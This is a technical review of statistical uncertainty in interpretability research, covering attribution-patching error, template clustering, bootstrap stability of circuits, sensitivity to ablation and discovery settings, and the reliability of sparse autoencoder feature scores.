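A Hessian term that is large relative to the gradient estimate can warn that the estimate is inaccurate. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names (head 11 in layer 4) ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient method, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The ratio of the Hessian term to the estimate was 1.32 for this head, far above the suggested cutoff of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that cutoff flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

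A researcher can also estimate the gradient method's bias by running exact patching on a random sample of the prompts. Suppose the gradient method gives a mean effect of −0.20 over 10,000 prompts, and exact patching on 100 of them gives effects that are on average 0.20 lower than the gradient method's. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 between prompts, its standard error is 0.01, and the corrected estimate of the mean patching effect is −0.40 ± 0.02.

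Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tried a correction of this kind on attention heads. It works when a head's error recurs from prompt to prompt. On a fact-completion task, it cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models, but on IOI in one of those models, it raised the error by 52%. They had used the size of the gradient scores to choose what to measure exactly, and the failure is consistent with a bias from that choice. Random selection would make the correction unbiased, but it would require more measurements for the same coverage of important heads.

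### Prompts that share a template

The 5% standard error above assumed 100 independent prompts, but IOI prompts come from templates, and a head may well have a larger effect in some templates than in others.

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between templates instead of within them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template. With 10 templates of 10 prompts each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample size is 100/3.7, or about 27. If the coefficient of variation is 0.5, the relative standard error is 0.5/√27, or almost 10%.

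Adding more prompts from the same templates barely improves precision. With 1,000 prompts per template, the 10,000 prompts would give about as much precision as 33 independent ones. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, so if ρ were 0.3 for the head in question, even their 100,000 prompts would give only about as much precision as 50 independent ones. The value of 0.3 is assumed here, but anyone with the separate scores can estimate ρ.

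The correction is needed for some claims but not others. The table uses the same 100 scores throughout, with a mean effect of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

| The claim is about | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 prompts | 0 | 0.40 exactly |
| New prompts from these 10 templates | 0.017 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| New prompts from new templates of the same kind | 0.038 | 0.31 to 0.49 |

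The last interval uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten templates give only a rough estimate of how much templates differ.

Researchers have measured how clustering affects the standard errors of benchmark scores, and the effect can be large. Miller found that allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but added only 10% on another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Studies that intervene on activations also have clustered data. *PRISM* (2026), which tests such interventions in models that call software tools, has 800 responses per main condition, drawn from 40 scenarios in 19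 families, and warns against treating them as 800 independent cases.

The bootstrap can account for clustering if it resamples whole templates instead of single prompts. For its pooled patching results, *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) resamples at several levels, first models, then datasets within models, then pairs. It still treats two patches that share a base prompt as separate pairs, so its intervals may be slightly too narrow.

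The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 test items and got a p-value of 0.18 for an effect on harmful answers, where the standard formula gave 0.025. A few resamples with hardly any variation in harmful answers had distorted the bootstrap p-value, even though 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect. For patching, writing thirty more templates would help more than using a more sophisticated formula.

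### Pairing

Patching has a statistical advantage because it compares the same prompt with and without the patch. Suppose the logit difference varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the patched and unpatched values have a correlation of 0.99. The change from patching then has a standard deviation of about 0.21, and its standard error over 100 prompts is 0.02. Using separate sets of 100 prompts for the patched and unpatched runs would give a standard error of 0.21, and reducing that to 0.02 would take 100 times as many prompts.

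A paper that compares two heads should report a confidence interval for the difference between their effects, because readers can't work it out from the two separate error bars. Suppose the mean effects are 0.40 and 0.36, each with a standard error of 0.02, so their 95% intervals overlap. If both scores come from the same prompts and have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 0.015 to 0.065, which excludes zero and is evidence that the heads differ.

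*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) extends the pairing to a control by comparing, on each question, the effect of a patch with the effect of a random change of equal size. This checks whether any change of that size would have the same effect. The patch location was chosen using 128 questions and tested on 512 others, because the highest score in a search is partly luck. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had a true effect of zero and a standard error of 0.02, the largest measured effect would still average about 0.05. An ordinary confidence interval around that score, computed from the same prompts, would not account for the search.

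### Ratios and skewed effects

Researchers often divide an effect by the gap between the clean and counterfactual logit differences, to express it as a share of the behaviour. Doing this prompt by prompt can badly distort the average share if some prompts have a small gap. Suppose 99 prompts have a gap of 3.4 and an effect of 0.4, a share of 12%, and one prompt has a gap of 0.02 and an effect of 0.2, a share of 1,000%. The average share is 22%. Dividing the average effect by the average gap gives 12%, and a bootstrap that resamples prompts and recomputes both averages gives a confidence interval for this ratio.

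Hanna and colleagues divide averages in their faithfulness score. The gap is large on IOI, at 3.77. On their task of naming a word's category, which they score by probabilities, it is only 0.28, even after they dropped every prompt on which GPT-2 small did poorly. Dropping those prompts is reasonable when a task is hard for the model, but the results then apply only to prompts on which it does well.

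Some effects are so skewed that the mean is far from the effect on most prompts. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that the effect of swapping activations between two contexts varied over orders of magnitude. The paper averages the logarithms of the effects and converts the result back, which gives a geometric mean. For effects of 0.1, 1 and 10, the geometric mean is 1 and the ordinary mean is 3.7, so a confidence interval for one can't be used for the other. Signed patching effects are often negative, and this method can't be applied to them because logarithms require positive numbers.

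For a mean, moderate skew matters less as the number of independent prompts grows. But the usual interval for a correlation assumes that the two variables are jointly normal, and with heavy-tailed data its coverage can stay wrong no matter how large the sample is. Edge scores are probably heavy-tailed, since most are near zero and a few are large. A bootstrap would be safer for the correlation between EAP and exact patching, but resampling individual edges would again assume that they are independent, and edges in the same network share components.

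## Does the same circuit come back when the prompts are resampled or reworded?

Researchers can measure how much of a circuit comes back when they repeat the discovery procedure on other prompts, though they can't put an error bar on the whole circuit. If they have no other prompts, they can use the bootstrap to imitate new samples by drawing from the original prompts with replacement.

### The circuit bootstrap

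For a dataset of n prompt pairs, the procedure is:

1. Draw n pairs from the dataset at random, with replacement. Some pairs will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Rerun the whole discovery method on this new dataset, both the scoring of edges and the selection.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2, say 100 times, to get 100 circuits.
4. Compare every two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number found in either.
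5. For each edge, record its selection frequency, the share of the 100 circuits that contain it.

The mean Jaccard index summarises how stable the whole circuit is, and the selection frequencies show which edges appear in only some of the resamples. Step 2 has to include selecting the edges, because a researcher who finds the circuit once and then resamples prompts only to measure its faithfulness is treating the set of edges as known.

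Méloux and colleagues ran this procedure with 100 resamples on GPT-2 small and on two versions of Meta's open model Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They found circuits with EAP-IG, the gradient method that blends the clean and counterfactual prompts. The tasks were IOI, year completion, and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must follow "The worker" with a singular verb and "The workers" with a plural one. They also reran discovery on freshly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. All three averages fall below it, the last two by 0.01 or less.

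Two circuits with the same number of edges share 72% of them at an index of 0.561 and 88% at 0.790. Both indices are far above chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives the expected index for two random circuits of k edges as about k/(2E − k), where E is the number of edges in the model. For 20 edges in GPT-2 small, that is 0.0003.

The averages combine very different cases:

| Task and model | Edges in the circuit from the original data | Mean Jaccard, bootstrap | Mean Jaccard, fresh datasets |
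|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Year completion, Llama | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Year completion, Llama Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement, Llama | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge. Without that result, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. On IOI in the base Llama model, the index averaged 0.39 across pairs of circuits, but this mean is not typical of individual pairs. The standard deviation was 0.33, so some pairs must have been very similar and others almost entirely different.

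### How little noise it takes

A circuit either includes an edge or excludes it, so a small change in an edge's score can change the circuit. Suppose two edges have true mean effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts. With 100 independent prompts, each mean has a standard error of 0.005. If the errors in the two means are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.007, so the gap of 0.01 is only 1.4 standard errors. The edges will swap order in about 8% of new samples. If the cutoff for the circuit lies between them, each swap replaces one edge with the other.

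Real circuits have many edges near the cutoff, which makes a swap more likely. Suppose ten edges inside the circuit have true scores of 0.10 and ten outside it have true scores of 0.09. The lowest measured score among the first ten would typically be about 0.092, and the highest among the other ten about 0.098. Most new samples would swap at least one edge, even though every score is accurate to within a few per cent. Quadrupling the number of prompts would cut the chance of a swap between any one of the inside edges and any one of the outside edges from 8% to 0.2%, but there could be other pairs only 0.001 apart, which would still swap often.

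The selection rule can amplify the noise further. Méloux and colleagues started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more until a path ran from the model's input to its output. The method also removes any edge that isn't on such a path. If a head's only incoming edge narrowly misses the cutoff, the method removes the head's outgoing edges too, however high their scores.

A small difference between circuits also lowers the Jaccard index sharply when the circuits are small. The two Llama circuits for IOI, for example, have just seven edges. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge share six of eight distinct edges, for an index of 0.75. That is below the 0.8 bar, even though the circuits are nearly the same. Two circuits of equal size need at least nine edges each to differ in one and still reach 0.8. With 100 edges each, they can differ in 11, so a single bar for all sizes makes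 little sense.

The Jaccard index doesn't distinguish nested circuits from circuits that each contain edges the other lacks, either. If one analysis finds 10 edges and another finds the same 10 plus 10 more, the index is 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one. For IOI circuits from runs with different random seeds, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93, so the circuits differed mostly in how many edges they included.

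The overlap a researcher needs depends on how the circuit will be used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits from two draws of examples had Jaccard indices of 0.77 on one task and 0.58 on another, but their steering vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping a few edges has little effect on it. An index of 0.58 would be a bigger problem for a researcher who wanted to identify which edges belong to the circuit.

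### Why did the bootstrap do worse than fresh data?

It is odd that the overlap is only 0.561 for bootstrap samples but 0.790 for fresh data. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits others, but its average score varies between resamples about as much as the average over the same number of new prompts would. Circuits from two bootstrap samples should therefore overlap about as much as circuits from two fresh datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues attribute the low bootstrap figure to EAP-IG's sensitivity to the data sample, but that sensitivity would lower the figure for fresh data as well.

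A likelier explanation is that the two conditions used different prompts. For IOI and year completion, the bootstrap resampled a dataset that Hanna and colleagues had published, while the fresh prompts came from separate generators. On IOI in the base Llama model, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with only 15% for the circuits from fresh data. The circuit from the original dataset already disagreed with the model on 65%, so something about those prompts was producing poor circuits even without resampling.

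Year completion fits this explanation less well. In the base Llama model, the error rates were similar (21% for the bootstrap and 24% for fresh data), but the Jaccard index was 0.42 for the bootstrap and 0.74 for fresh data. The fresh datasets would produce such a gap if they had more prompts than the original. Bootstrapping one of the fresh datasets would test both explanations, because both conditions would then have the same type and number of prompts.

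The instability of a circuit that disagrees with its model on two-thirds of prompts is also weak evidence about good circuits. GPT-2 small on IOI is a fairer test. Its bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 11% of prompts and had a mean index of 0.67, while those from fresh data disagreed on 3% and had an index of 0.88. In their summary for general readers, Méloux and colleagues conclude that many published circuits deserve more caution than they get. That seems right, but a circuit would probably change less than 0.561 suggests if another laboratory drew its own sample of the same kind.

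### What a selection frequency means

The bootstrap works well for an edge's mean score, but it can be misleading about whether the edge belongs in the circuit. An edge whose true mean lies exactly at a fixed threshold enters the circuit in half of all fresh samples, so two independent studies would agree on whether to include it 50% of the time.

A bootstrap starts from one sample, in which the edge's mean falls a little above or below the threshold by chance, and the resampled means center on that sample mean. If the sample mean is one standard error above the threshold, the edge will appear in about 84% of resamples. If it is two standard errors below, the edge will appear in about 2%. Across all the samples a researcher might have started from, the edge's selection frequency is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and two resamples of the same data give the same result for the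 edge two-thirds of the time on average. More prompts don't help, because the sample mean's typical distance from the threshold shrinks at the same rate as the spread of the resampled means.

If an edge is selected in 95% of bootstrap resamples, that therefore does not give 95% confidence that it belongs in the circuit. Among 100 edges exactly at the threshold, about five would be selected in more than 95% of resamples by chance. For edges near the threshold, the bootstrap also makes a circuit look more stable than fresh data would. Méloux and colleagues found the opposite, which is another reason to suspect a difference in the prompts.

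Selection frequencies are still useful for finding doubtful edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes the entries in a circuit-finding competition, notes that some edges get positive EAP-IG scores in one sample and negative in another. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to drop such edges, and their circuits were more faithful than those of earlier methods on several tasks. They also changed two other parts of the selection procedure, so the improvement can't be attributed to the bootstrap alone.

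Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn selection frequencies into a guarantee. They rerun discovery 1,000 times, deleting each prompt with probability p each time. An edge is in the circuit if its selection probability is above a threshold τ, and out if its probability of exclusion is above τ. Otherwise the method abstains, and the final circuit omits the edge. With 99.9% confidence, each in-or-out decision would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

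r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives r = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one prompt. Anani and colleagues reach values of r as high as 59 on larger datasets, but that requires p above 0.988, so each run has to find the circuit from about 1% of the prompts.

On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the discovery method, the certified IOI circuit needed 12.9% of the model's edges to reach perfect accuracy, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit. For year completion, the figures were 1% and 4%. These are the best results after tuning p and τ for each task, but they suggest that many of the unstable edges weren't needed for the task. The guarantee covers only edits to one or 59 prompts in a single dataset. It doesn't extend to a new sample, such as a second laboratory would use, in which every prompt is replaced.

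### A steadier score

If noise in the scores causes the instability, a better score should reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it takes gradients at small steps between the counterfactual prompt and the clean one. But where EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change during its own step and adds up the products:

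EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) × (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

CEAP: Σₖ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the activation after k of the K steps and gₖ is the gradient at that point.

The CEAP and EAP-IG scores can differ a lot when an activation changes unevenly along the path. Suppose it rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the output doesn't respond to it, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second half, where the output rises by 2 per unit of activation. Its contribution is 0 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.0 by the average gradient of 1, for a score of 1.0.

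Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while EAP-IG can reverse the order. In their counterexample, one branch changes the output by 2/3 and another by 1, but EAP-IG scores the weaker branch 11% higher. The theorem doesn't imply that CEAP's scores vary less between samples than EAP-IG's, because an inaccurate score can still be stable if its error is the same in every sample.

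The evidence for stability is therefore experimental. Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts for each task, drew four sets of 1,000, and found a circuit from each set. They did this separately for each sentence template, on the same three tasks, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. Four circuits give only six pairs, and each circuit appears in three of them, so the spread of the six Jaccard indices is a rough guide to their uncertainty. Wu and colleagues ran both methods with 200 steps along the path, whereas Hanna and colleagues had found five sufficient in practice, so the comparison may not hold with fewer steps.

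Using more data also makes the circuit more stable. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which looks for circuits in image models, the overlap between circuits from repeated runs rises steadily with the number of images, as we would expect if much of the instability is ordinary sampling noise.

A circuit's faithfulness score can vary widely between prompts even when its edges are stable. Wu and colleagues found a subject-verb template on which most prompts had low unfaithfulness (the distance of faithfulness from 1), but one scored about 20. The usual cause is a small denominator, which can also distort effects expressed as a share of the behaviour. For example, if the full model's behaviour changes by 0.01 between the counterfactual and clean prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.05, unfaithfulness is 4, although the two changes differ by only 0.04.

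They also found that when the model's behaviour changes more, the most important edges account for a larger share of the change, which they call selective contribution scaling. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of the behaviour on prompts where the behaviour changes less. They regard this variance as largely benign, and the absolute gaps between circuit and model support this view because they tend to be smaller on the prompts with the worst scores. Their remedy is to divide averages, as Hanna and colleagues do.

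### Different templates, different circuits

A better score or more prompts won't help if the model itself handles different wordings differently. Wang and colleagues built their IOI dataset from templates in two name orders, so the answer, "Mary", comes first in some sentences ("When Mary and John") and second in others ("When John and Mary"). *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reported that GPT-2 small used subtly different circuits for the two orders, although the main heads matched those in the published circuit.

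*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits clustered by prompt format. The model used a common component for both name orders, but the signals that component received depended on the order. When the answer came second, the signal marked the second item in a pair, whereas when the answer came first, the model relied on more general cues, such as words in parallel structures. A circuit averaged over both orders would contain the edges used for each, and might not describe what happens on either kind of prompt.

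Wu and colleagues found a much sharper division on subject-verb agreement. They took 1,000 prompts from many templates, found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and compared every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

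They give one example of how badly a circuit can transfer from one sentence to another. One sentence began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other began "The teachers the", followed by a second noun with which the verb had to agree. The circuits for the two sentences had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second sentence, the full model gave the correct verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and the sentence's own circuit gave it 0.07 more. The circuit from the senators sentence gave the correct form 0.22 less probability than the wrong one. They picked out this single pair, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

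They also tested whether sparse models, trained with most of their weights at zero, would use one circuit for all templates. On a task of closing quotation marks in Python code, the mean index between templates was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model of similar performance. On a second coding task, it was 0.39 in both. Sparsity didn't produce a single circuit for all templates, but these values are well above the roughly 0.03 expected for two random circuits of that size, about 5% of all edges. Circuits evidently depend on the template more in some tasks than in others.

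Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are endless. That is a fair objection to claims about "the circuit for subject-verb agreement", but it doesn't apply to claims about a stated list of templates. Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. But then "one circuit performs this task" would be true by definition, and the interesting claim would be about which prompts belong to the task.

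### Reconciling the two results

The mean index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts and the near-zero overlap between templates come from largely different tests. Méloux and colleagues' paraphrase average covers only IOI and year completion, because they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. (On the same five combinations of model and task, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for fresh data.) Their agreement prompts all had the same form, "The" followed by a noun. The near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small came from agreement templates with quite different grammar.

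They also pooled many prompts before finding each circuit, while Wu and colleagues found one circuit per prompt for this comparison. Pooling can completely hide differences between templates. Suppose one edge has an effect of 0.4 in one template and 0 in another, and a second edge has the reverse. In any dataset with equal numbers of each template, both edges average 0.2. Both will enter the circuit every time, giving a Jaccard index of 1, although no prompt uses both. Rewording the sentences wouldn't change this result if the mix of templates stayed roughly the same.

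Circuit size probably also matters. Using their standard EAP-IG settings on the original data, Méloux and colleagues found circuits with at most 26 edges, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed up to 6,000 edges in their IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The few strongest edges might be common to many wordings even if the thousands of weaker ones are not.

These explanations are compatible, and an experiment that needs fairly little compute could separate them. A researcher could find one circuit from 1,000 prompts in each template, at several sizes, and report the mean index within templates and between them. If the index were 0.9 within templates and 0.1 between them, a pooled circuit would be reproducible but describe a mixture of mechanisms. If both were 0.9, the pooled circuit would be a reasonable summary. Resampling from a fixed mixture can't distinguish these cases. Mahale's IOI analyses varied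 the method as well as the data. Holding the prompt sample or the wording constant barely reduced how often two analyses led to different statements about the circuit's size and main layers, while holding the evaluation metric constant reduced it far more.

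## How much does the result depend on the researcher's choice of method?

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't include the kind of variation Mahale found between evaluation metrics, because the researcher holds the method fixed while computing it. In an invented example, a circuit's faithfulness is 87% ± 2% when the researcher replaces the rest of the network's activations with averages, and 70% ± 2% when the replacements come from counterfactual prompts. Using more prompts would narrow both intervals but not close the 17-point gap. The bootstrap wouldn't reveal the gap either, because it applies the same method to every resample of the prompts. Each interval may be correct for its own quantity, but a reader who sees only the first can't know that a reasonable alternative method gives 70%.

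### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

An early demonstration came from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Tests of faithfulness use ablation, which means overwriting activations to remove the information they carry, and the researcher has to decide:

- how finely to divide the network (into layers, heads, neurons or learned features);
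- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths from input to output;
- what to put in place of the activation (zeros, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt);
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a counterfactual one;
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it.

Seven earlier papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and Conmy and colleagues, had used seven different combinations.

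Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit. The original score of 87% came from ablating whole heads with average activations at particular token positions. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with ones from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Since Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as edges at particular positions, ablating edges at those positions tests their hypothesis most directly. The median score on that test was well over 100%, so the circuit alone typically gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did.

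Even "ablation with average activations" doesn't fully specify a method. The score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template.

More data can't settle which of these scores is right. Methods can disagree even when researchers know what every edge in a network does, as they do for small transformers whose weights are compiled from a program with a tool called Tracr. One such transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges supplies only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge's activation with its value from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge is not in the circuit by that test, but replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information, so a test that uses zeros includes the edge.

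Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, but the algorithms relied on replacing activations with those from other prompts. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and compared all three with the circuit for replacements from other prompts. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

### Settings of the discovery method

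The choice of method also affects which edges researchers find. Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and ran seven versions of gradient-based discovery on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The versions differed in how they approximated patching, whether they aggregated scores by sum or median, and whether the replacement activations were averages or came from counterfactual prompts. The table compares the median circuit of the seven with the circuit least like it. The numbers of shared edges follow from the circuits' sizes and their Jaccard index.

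| Task | Edges in the median circuit | Edges in the least similar circuit | Jaccard index | Edges shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year completion | 28 | 10 | 0.086 | 3 |
| IOI | 6 | 9 | 0.071 | 1 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 25 | 24 | 0.531 | 17 |

Size accounts for part of the low overlap on year completion, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't have an index above 0.36. But seven of the ten edges in the smaller circuit were missing from the larger one, which the difference in size doesn't explain. For the base Llama model, size fully accounts for the lowest index on IOI, 0.016, because the larger circuit had 448 edges and contained all seven edges of the smaller one.

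The IOI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Two versions found the same six edges but had error rates of 69% and 82%, probably because they also used different replacement activations when testing the circuit. In GPT-2 small, where the IOI circuits worked much better, three versions found the same 20-edge circuit. Another found five edges, only one of which was among the 20.

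Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once on year completion in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so more than 98% were always left out. The circuits varied in which of the 464 they included. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits and the fiftieth most common in 49%.

In a separate experiment, they made the counterfactuals by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most variable, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They conclude that the circuit depends on the noise amplitude and recommend reporting results across a range of amplitudes. Directly comparing a circuit found at 0.05 with one found at 1 would be a clearer test of whether the amplitude changes which components are in the circuit.

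### Ties, and which graph to report

Some choices of method are so small that a paper might not mention them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary network with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero, to see whether the two used the same attention heads. In each network, they ranked 1,024 heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them and kept the top ten. The Jaccard index between the two sets was 0.67 on problems that both networks solved and 0.55 on near misses.

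Many heads had equal counts, however, and the ranking broke ties by list order. If all 1,024 heads had tied in both networks, this rule would have picked the first ten in each and produced a perfect index of 1. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, using the same circuits and counts, the index fell to about 0.03 on both sets of problems. A separate analysis that scored individual weights had no ties at the cutoff, and its index was 0.0059, compared with 0.0053 expected by chance. Sheng and Fu had computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the original figures, but these couldn't have revealed the problem because every resample used the same rule for ties.

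An overlap score is also hard to interpret without the score expected by chance. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the two networks had an overlap index of 0.16 on the problems both solved, almost the same as a random baseline of 0.155. Repeating the extraction on a single network gave 0.78 to 0.80, at or just below the threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit. But in the sparse network, random selections of the same size would have scored 0.75 to 0.77.

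The relative sizes of the circuits varied less. Sheng and Fu started reinforcement learning from three different checkpoints. For each of these conditions, they extracted a compact core circuit, a broader graph that included the surrounding routing components, and a graph pruned to stay within a set loss. They then ranked the three conditions by the share of components in each type of graph. For the core circuit, the ranking was the same in two extraction runs. For each of the other two graphs, the ranking was the same whether they treated a head's query and key inputs, which determine where it attends, as one component or two.

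With the pruned graph, that agreement held at all five loss limits from 0.04 to 0.20, but the ranking itself changed between 0.04 and 0.08. Bootstrapping over sparsity levels and training seeds reversed the order of one pair of conditions in 23% of resamples. Even a stable ranking by size wouldn't show that repeated extractions find the same components.

### Scores for features

Researchers also use automated interpretability to score sparse autoencoder features. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature. A second model tests the description, for example by using it to predict which other texts activate the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features, changing one choice at a time, to find out how much the scores depend on the procedure.

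They report the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between features rather than between repeated scores of the same feature. A value of 1 means the choice has no effect on the scores, and they regard anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M on four types of score. Detection tests whether the description predicts which texts activate the feature, and simulation tests whether it predicts how strongly they do. Fuzzing tests whether marked words in a text fit the description, and purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations are confined to the described concept.

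| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The random draw of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| The model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The estimate of 0.30 for fuzzing comes from only two description-writing models, and its 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 0.65.

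The random draw is the most troubling source of variation, because nobody cares which ten of a feature's hundred most activating texts the first model sees. A researcher can reduce this noise by averaging scores over several draws. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of m draws has a correlation of m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r). For detection, averaging five draws would raise the correlation from 0.18 to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws. For simulation and purity the correlation is about zero, so averaging a few draws wouldn't help much. The correlation can also be low because the features are all about equally interpretable, in which case the scores can't rank them even if each error is small.

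Variation between text collections is harder to interpret because features may be specialised. A feature that responds to computer code, for example, may correctly receive a different score on Wikipedia. But the instability also appeared between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

These choices matter because researchers use the scores to compare SAE designs. In both models and on all four scores, the procedural choices together accounted for more variance than SAE design. For simulation in Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The percentages are approximate because van der Ben and colleagues compared only three designs and did not run every combination of choices.

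An average over many features can still be precise. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) ran six quality measures from SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite, five times each on the same sparse autoencoder. The mean automated interpretability score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. The scores for individual features could still be unreliable, because the benchmark averages over 1,000 features. If each feature's score had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.13, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.004.

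Chanin also calculates how far apart two SAEs must score for a single run of each to be evidence of a difference. If a measure has standard deviation s over five runs, the gap must exceed 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s. For the most reliable measure, which uses a few features to classify texts from 113 datasets, the threshold was 0.008 or less. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting a set number of features makes one concept harder to recognize without doing the same to others. With 50 features deleted, its threshold was 0.083 and its mean score only 0.094, so a single run could hardly distinguish an SAE with that score from one that scored close to zero.

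These thresholds cover only reruns of the benchmark on one trained SAE. Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each, and on nine measures a different variant scored best for each seed. If the best variant were random, the chance of this happening on any one measure would be 3/8. Only seven of 34 measures could confidently separate the variants, and four of those measured how well the SAE reconstructed the activations.

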